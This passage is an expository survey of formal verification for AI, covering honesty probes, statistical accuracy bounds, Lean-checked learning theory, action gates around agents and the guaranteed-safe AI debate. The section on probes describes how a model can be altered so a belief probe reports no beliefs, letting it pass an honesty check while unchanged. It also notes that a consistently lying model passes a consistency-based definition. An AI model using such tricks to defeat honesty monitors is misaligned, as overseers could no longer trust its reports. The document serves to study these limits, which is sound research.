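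Assertion is the easiest of the three to recognise, but no formula defines it. A novelist whose character calls the earth flat is not asserting that it is flat. Someone who says "great idea" sarcastically is asserting that the idea is bad. An answer can also mislead without asserting anything false. If a user asks whether the tests passed, the reply "I ran all the tests" may be true but lead the user to believe they passed when some failed.

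`neg` and `Claim` implicitly depend on a notion of truth. The claim that 17 is prime corresponds to a Lean proposition whose meaning is already defined. "The bridge can carry a truck" would require a model of the bridge, and it is unclear what facts would make "your essay is good" true. The definition of `Honest` compares claims only with beliefs, but it still depends on a notion of truth, because calling something a belief requires saying what the model takes to be true.

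For belief, researchers could try a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model. They would collect statements labelled true or false, record the list of numbers h that the model computes at some layer for each, and train weights w and a bias b to separate the two kinds. Belief then gets an exact definition:

```text
Believes(prompt, claim)    means    w · h(prompt, claim) + b  >  0
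```

With a similar classifier for assertion, the property becomes a statement about networks, and one could in principle prove it by bound propagation. However, the theorem would be about the probe, which may have learned which statements people commonly make or which ones sound confident. In the training examples, such statements are often also true.

A small change to the model can make it satisfy the definition whether or not it is actually honest. Suppose the layer that the probe reads feeds directly into a matrix multiplication. Someone adds the same vector to h for every input and adjusts the next layer's biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, the model writes the same texts as before. With a suitable vector, the probe's value is now always negative, so by the definition the model believes nothing and is honest. Retraining the probe would undo this change, but nobody could tell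 from the theorem that the probe needed retraining.

One could instead define a model's belief as its answer to the same question in another conversation. The theorem would then show that the model's answers are consistent, so a model that always tells the same lie would pass.

### Secrecy was once an informal idea too

The strongest reply is that people have said this before about other concepts and were wrong. Secrecy once seemed to depend on the attacker's cleverness and on what information the attacker would find useful. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave definitions that avoid both problems. One standard form is a game:

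The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, and a coin toss decides which one the system encrypts. The attacker then sees the encrypted message and guesses which of the two it came from.

The system is secure if no efficient attacker
is right noticeably more than half the time.
```

The requirement covers every efficient attacker and lets the attacker choose the two messages, so nobody has to describe a particular attacker or define which messages would be most useful to tell apart. Cryptographers later strengthened the definition to cover attackers who can also get other messages decrypted.

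Privacy has a similar history, but the definition that succeeded is weaker than what people first wanted. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Cynthia Dwork showed in 2006 that no useful database can achieve this. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who were not in the study. Differential privacy, the definition that succeeded, limits only what the output reveals about a person because their record was included.

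The failed attempts to define honesty and harm don't prove that no definition is possible. Perhaps a future theory of how language models represent facts will lead to a definition of belief that people accept, and honesty could be defined in terms of it. Researchers could test that definition of honesty the way cryptographers test their definitions, by looking for a system that meets it but is obviously dishonest.

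To apply the method from cryptography to harm, one could require that no attacker gains anything from access to the chatbot. But if this has to hold for every possible attacker, the chatbot can't reveal any useful fact, because some attacker could use it. Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key and the attacker doesn't. Nothing similar distinguishes the programmer from the burglar when they ask about the security flaw, unless the chatbot can check who they are. Even then, a programmer with a verified identity could also be a burglar.

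Perception is harder to specify formally than secrecy or differential privacy. Those two properties limit how much an output reveals about an input, which can be stated without knowing what the input means. Whether an image shows a pedestrian depends on what people call a pedestrian, and people don't use a formal definition to decide that.

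## Can data, learned models or narrower claims replace a missing specification?

Nobody can write a formula that identifies the images showing a pedestrian, but people can label ten thousand photographs. The labels serve as the specification for those photographs, and statistical methods extend the result to new photographs from the same source. A developer can also use a second network to define the concept, prove something only about the software around the network being checked, or build a mathematical model of the part of the world where harm could occur.

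### A bound from labelled examples

Suppose a classifier gets 9,700 of 10,000 test images right. Its true accuracy p is the probability that it gets a new image from the same source right. Nobody knows p, and the 10,000 images may have been unusually easy. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how likely that is:

```text
probability that  (accuracy on m examples) ≥ p + ε     ≤     exp(−2ε²m)
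```

To prove it, let Xᵢ be 1 if the classifier is right on example i and 0 if it is wrong. For any s > 0,

```text
probability that  (X₁ − p) + … + (Xₘ − p)  ≥  mε

  ≤   average of exp( s·(X₁ − p) + … + s·(Xₘ − p) )  /  exp(smε)
  =   ( average of exp(s·(X − p)) )ᵐ  /  exp(smε)
  ≤   exp( ms²/8 − smε )
  =   exp(−2ε²m)                                   for s = 4ε
```

The first step is Markov's inequality: a positive quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its average divided by t. The second step uses the assumption that the examples are independent. The third step bounds the logarithm of the average of exp(s·(X − p)) as a function of s. At s = 0, its value and slope are both 0. Its second derivative is always the variance of some quantity between 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4, so the logarithm is at most s²/8.

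Setting exp(−2ε²m) to 0.01 gives 99% confidence. With m = 10,000, ε = √(ln 100 / 20,000), or about 0.0152, so the true accuracy is at least 97% − 1.52% = 95.48%. The 99% describes the test procedure. If someone repeated the whole test many times with fresh images, at most one repetition in a hundred would give a lower bound above the true accuracy.

The size of the network does not appear in the formula, and the proof does not use the weights. The same calculation therefore works for a model with a trillion parameters, which is too large for any bound propagation method.

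### When the classifier has seen the data

The proof assumes that nobody used the examples to choose the classifier. A program that memorises its training images and guesses on all others scores 100% on the training images, whatever its true accuracy.

One can still get a bound from training data by covering every classifier that training could have produced. If there are K of them, the probability that at least one looks better than it is by ε is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities:

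```text
K · exp(−2ε²m)  =  δ        gives        ε  =  √( ln(K/δ) / (2m) )
```

K appears only inside a logarithm, so the correction is small for a short list of candidates. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, going from one candidate to a thousand raises ε from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. For a network whose weights take up B bits, however, K is 2ᴮ and ln K is about 0.69 · B. A network with a million 32-bit weights would need about 11 million training examples before the bound ruled out anything.

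Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved both bounds in Rocq, as part of a system named MLCert. Their theorem treats training as an arbitrary function from training sets to weights. TensorFlow can therefore do the training, and nobody has to verify TensorFlow. They trained two small networks with ten hidden units on the digits from EMNIST and asked for a confidence of 99.9999999%:

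| | 2-bit weights | 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size of all parameters | 15,944 bits | 127,104 bits |
| Accuracy on 240,000 training images | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy on 40,000 test images | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Lower bound from the training images | 77% | 53% |
| Lower bound from the test images | 91% | 94% |

The less accurate network has the better guarantee from training data because it has far fewer possible settings. Both bounds from the test images are 1.6 points below the measured accuracy.

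Rocq checked the inequalities, given a few axioms about floating-point numbers, vectors and two textbook results. It did not check the accuracies in the table, which came from running the exported networks with unverified scripts. The proof also does not rule out that these 40,000 images were an unlucky draw for which the bound is false.

The tighter bound also requires test images that the team did not use to choose the network. If the team tries a thousand versions and publishes the one with the best test score, K is at least a thousand. If the scores also influence which versions the team builds next, K has to include the versions it would have built after different scores.

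### Learning theory in Lean

Some infinite families of classifiers are still easy to learn. A decision stump compares one number with a threshold, for instance answering "yes" when x is at most t. There are infinitely many thresholds, so the bound with K is useless. In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019), Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean that stumps are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable.

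In the textbook argument, the learner uses the largest "yes" example as its threshold, so it can be wrong only between that example and the true threshold t. If any example falls into the shortest interval ending at t that contains at least 1% of the probability, the learner's error is at most 1%. The chance that n independent examples all miss this interval is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is below 1% for n ≥ 459.

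Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved a more general bound. Give each of n sample points a random sign, +1 or −1, and see how well the best function in the family can match the signs. The average result, R, is the family's Rademacher complexity. A family that can match random signs can also fit noise. If all the functions have values between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

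```text
for every function in the family:
    | average on the sample − true average |   ≤   2R  +  b·√( 2·ln(1/δ) / n )
```

For linear functions w · x, with w of length at most W and x of length at most X, they proved that R is at most XW/√n. With W = X = 1 and 10,000 examples, the whole bound is about 0.05 at 99% confidence, however many entries w has. Bounding a classifier's errors takes a further step, because one must apply the theorem to the loss computed from these functions.

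In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) went on to prove tighter bounds for least-squares regression by considering only functions close to the best one. People planned the proofs and Claude wrote them, producing some 30,000 lines of Lean without `sorry` or added axioms in about 500 hours of supervised work. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) builds on a Lean formalisation of the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which characterises the families of yes-or-no classifiers that can be learned from examples. The formalisation's developers checked it with comparator.

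None of these theorems alone gives a useful number for a large network, because someone still has to bound the complexity of the networks that training can produce. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) instead bounds how much the trained model can change when one training example is replaced. If the change is small, the model cannot have memorised much. The paper uses reachability analysis to compute this bound for a given training method and data set, without a proof assistant. In its largest case, a classification layer trained on top of a large language model, the bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound calculations.

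### When the data change

Everything so far assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the sample. If 5% of the images in use are of a new kind, such as night scenes, the classifier may get all of them wrong, and the guarantee of 95.48% falls to 0.95 · 95.48%, or about 90.7%. This calculation requires knowing the 5%, which nobody can determine from the old test set. Bagnall and Stewart also exclude attackers who tamper with the training data or the sampling. An attacker who controls the inputs needs only one misclassified image and can submit it every time.

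*How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) contains Lean-checked results for a setting without random sampling. Examples arrive one at a time, in any order, and the learner is told the correct answer after each prediction. Suppose an unknown threshold separates 1,000 ordered points, which gives 1,001 possible thresholds. A learner that always predicts what the majority of the remaining thresholds predict will make at most nine mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the examples, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those thresholds. This bound assumes that one of the thresholds fits all the correct answers. It also doesn't prevent dangerous predictions, because the learner gets feedback only after making them.

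Ruling out rare failures by testing takes very large samples. If a model fails with probability q, it passes m independent tests with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. Showing at 99% confidence that q is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. Even then, a model that answers a billion questions could fail about a thousand times.

People also have to be able to label the answers correctly. A sample of a chatbot's answers can bound how often raters would call an answer dishonest, but raters would label a lie as honest if it fooled them.

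### Letting a second network define the concept

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose to put a trained network into the specification. To state that a driving network f brakes at stop signs, they train a separate network g to recognise stop signs, and require

```text
for every image x:    if g(x) = "yes"  then  f(x) = "decelerate"
```

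This is an exact statement about two networks. Xie and colleagues turn both into equations with a shared input and use a modified version of Marabou to search for an image that g classifies as a stop sign but for which f does not brake. If no such image exists, the property holds for every combination of pixels.

Xie and colleagues tested a simplified version on MNIST digits and ten kinds of German traffic signs, using networks with three small hidden layers. For each class c, f had to output c whenever g detected c. On the traffic signs, reduced to 256 input values, the solver proved this in every case, which they attribute to the low resolution. On MNIST, it found a violation in every run except one, which reached the time limit.

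When a property covers all possible images, many of its violations look like random noise. To avoid these, Xie and colleagues used a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input but does so poorly for unusual images. They required the property to hold only where the reproduction was close, so their definition of a realistic image was also learned. The violations they show for MNIST looked like digits.

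A detector that misses signs makes the theorem easier to prove. If it never recognises a sign, every driving network has the property, just as every model counts as honest if the definition of belief assigns it no beliefs. More realistically, f and g might both miss signs covered in snow, and the theorem would still hold. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture. If g instead mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the solver reports a violation even though the driving network was right not to brake.

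One can combine the theorem with a statistical bound. If f brakes whenever g detects a sign, f misses no more signs than g. Suppose g misses 100 of 10,randomly chosen photographs of stop signs that were not used to train it. At 99% confidence, g misses at most 2.52% of stop signs from that source, and so does f. Testing f directly on the same photographs would give the same kind of bound without a solver. The proof helps when there are many driving networks to check, because only g needs testing, and repeated tests on the same photographs can make the bound less reliable. Xie and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a certification body such as Germany's TÜV could publish reference networks like g.

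### Regions that stand for a meaning

For sentences, Casadio and colleagues use a region of embeddings as the definition of a meaning. They measured how much a verified region is worth for the question of whether the user is talking to a robot. They started from 3,400 ways of asking it, represented each as 30 numbers, and generated 144,500 variants by changing letters and words:

| Region around each question | Regions verified by ERAN | Variants inside some region |
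|---|---|---|
| Each number within 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Each number within 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Box around variants with changed words | 1.80% | 47.67% |

Marabou raised the verification rate in the last row to 11.69%. Training the network on such regions helps a lot. On a similar task, recognising medical questions, α,β-CROWN eventually verified 88.41% of the boxes.

The boxes are reliable only if the rewordings that define them keep the original meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check a sample. Of 50 rewordings of the robot question produced by a language model, one person judged that 20% no longer had the same meaning, and the other judged that 24% didn't. In one case "you" had become "it", which turned a question about the chatbot into a question about computers in general. The two people often disagreed about which rewordings were wrong.

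The effect of such an error depends on which class the developer verifies. The filter will unnecessarily refuse a harmless sentence in a region meant only for dangerous requests, but it is guaranteed to let through a dangerous sentence in a region meant only for harmless ones. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter has to catch.

### Proving the rules around the model

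A developer can also leave the model unproved and put a checker between it and the outside world. Here is a simple one in Lean:

```lean
def gate {State Action : Type} (allowed : State → Action → Bool)
    (s : State) (a : Action) : Option Action :=
  if allowed s a = true then some a else none

theorem gate_safe {State Action : Type} (allowed : State → Action → Bool)
    (s : State) (a b : Action) (h : gate allowed s a = some b) :
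    allowed s b = true := by
  unfold gate at h
  split at h
  · cases h
    assumption
  · cases h
```

The model proposes an action `a`, and the gate passes it on only if the rule `allowed` permits it in the current state `s`. The theorem holds for every proposed action, so it covers every model, including an adversarial one. It assumes that the model can act only through the gate and that `s` correctly describes the actual state.

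In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) builds such checkers in Lean for several stages of a language model's work. Koomullil, who works for the company Ascendr, proposes that providers of AI for uses such as medicine and law attach a summary of the checks to each answer.

For agents, the rules are conditions on a file's location, owner and age, and on how many files the agent has already deleted. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions in a test environment and compared three set-ups. He had planned to provoke these actions with malicious instructions, but the agent's model, GPT-5, refused more than 95% of the time.

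| Set-up | Unsafe actions blocked, of 18 | Harmless file changes blocked, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 |
| List of forbidden patterns | 5 | 0 |
| Rules checked in Lean | 12 | 0 |

The Lean gate missed the 95% target that Koomullil had set in advance. None of the six actions it missed broke a declared rule, so its theorem held throughout. Five were deletions within the five-file limit, and the gate correctly stopped the sixth deletion. The other moved a recently changed file, and that command had no rule about file age. The log shows which rules to tighten. The experiment used only 18 hand-picked actions, so it gives little evidence of how often such gaps would occur elsewhere. The proofs about actions use no axioms, but as Koomullil points out, this does not show that the rules are adequate.

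Checking what a model writes is harder. In one of Koomullil's examples, a medical assistant reports 95% support for a recommendation, although the drug's label contradicts one of its claims about the patient's kidneys. His checker uses another model to split an answer into claims, and a model also scores how strongly each retrieved document supports or contradicts each claim. The checker blocks the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight. Lean proves that the program applies this threshold correctly, but the correctness of the split and the scores remains an assumption. The compiled proofs contain five lasting assumptions of this kind, including that two texts mean the same thing and that samples are independent.

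On questions from HotpotQA, a public benchmark, the checker caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. Whether these measured rates hold for other texts depends on the statistical assumptions discussed above. If the retrieved document is false, the checker passes an invented claim that agrees with it.

A checker may also replace a bad output, such as a work schedule that gives someone two shifts at once, instead of blocking it. This changes the function that users see but does not necessarily invalidate the earlier statistical guarantees. In *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier*, Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2022) proved that the usual bounds based on Rademacher complexity do not get larger when the model chooses among several classes or produces structured outputs.

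Rules of this kind can stop an agent from emailing anyone outside the company, but stopping it from lying to a colleague would require someone to write a rule that distinguishes a lie from a mistake.

### Modelling the world

The most ambitious proposal is to describe the harm itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. One form of the theorem would be

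```text
for every world w that the model allows:
    probability that the system causes an unacceptable outcome in w   ≤   ε
```

The proofs about the crosswind car and the dosing device already have this structure. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to much more capable systems and much larger parts of the world, with AI helping to write the models and find the proofs. A verifier could check each plan that an AI proposes rather than the network's weights, and a simpler controller could take over when no proof is available.

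Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible, and that people would not have to understand or trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small program can check it. They also propose extracting what a network has learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify, and building hardware that runs only programs with the required proofs.

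Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), first raising the same objection as Smith and Fetzer, that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. He adds that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology and human behaviour, for which no sufficiently accurate models exist. Even a perfect model, he argues, would need precise data about the current state of bodies or societies, which nobody can collect. He also doubts that advanced AI will remove these obstacles before it becomes dangerous itself.

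Proponents such as Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answer that a world model does not have to predict everything. It can allow for every possibility that engineers cannot exclude, and it can cover one limited task. The proof about the car, for example, needs only a limit on how fast the wind changes, not a weather forecast.

Caution has a price, which one can calculate for the dosing device. Its theorem assumed that the drug leaves the blood at the rate kₑ = 3.5, and failing kidneys could lower this to 0.35. If the model allows every rate in between, a proof has to cover the slowest one:

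```text
kₑ = 3.5 only:             each unit adds at most 0.0415      largest first dose  ≈  722
kₑ from 0.35 to 3.5:       each unit adds at most 0.0806      largest first dose  ≈  372
```

The wider model protects patients with failing kidneys, but it limits a patient with healthy kidneys to at most about half the former dose, which may be too little to cure the infection. For a pathogen or a political campaign, nobody knows a range for the relevant quantities that is wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to permit anything useful.

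Dickson's doubts about AI assistance with proofs look weaker than they did in 2024, since AI now writes large machine-checked proofs in days or weeks. But faster proofs do not supply the missing measurements.

The largest public test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally had three parts: mathematical tools for writing world models and checking proofs, AI systems trained to use these tools, and applications. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to spend £18 million on a separate organisation for the AI systems, because general-purpose models were improving fast enough to use the tools themselves. ARIA then focused on making the tools more broadly useful. The programme's chosen applications included energy networks, where engineers already have equations and measurements.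 Success there would show that the method works with a good world model, but would not answer Dickson's objection about biology and human behaviour.
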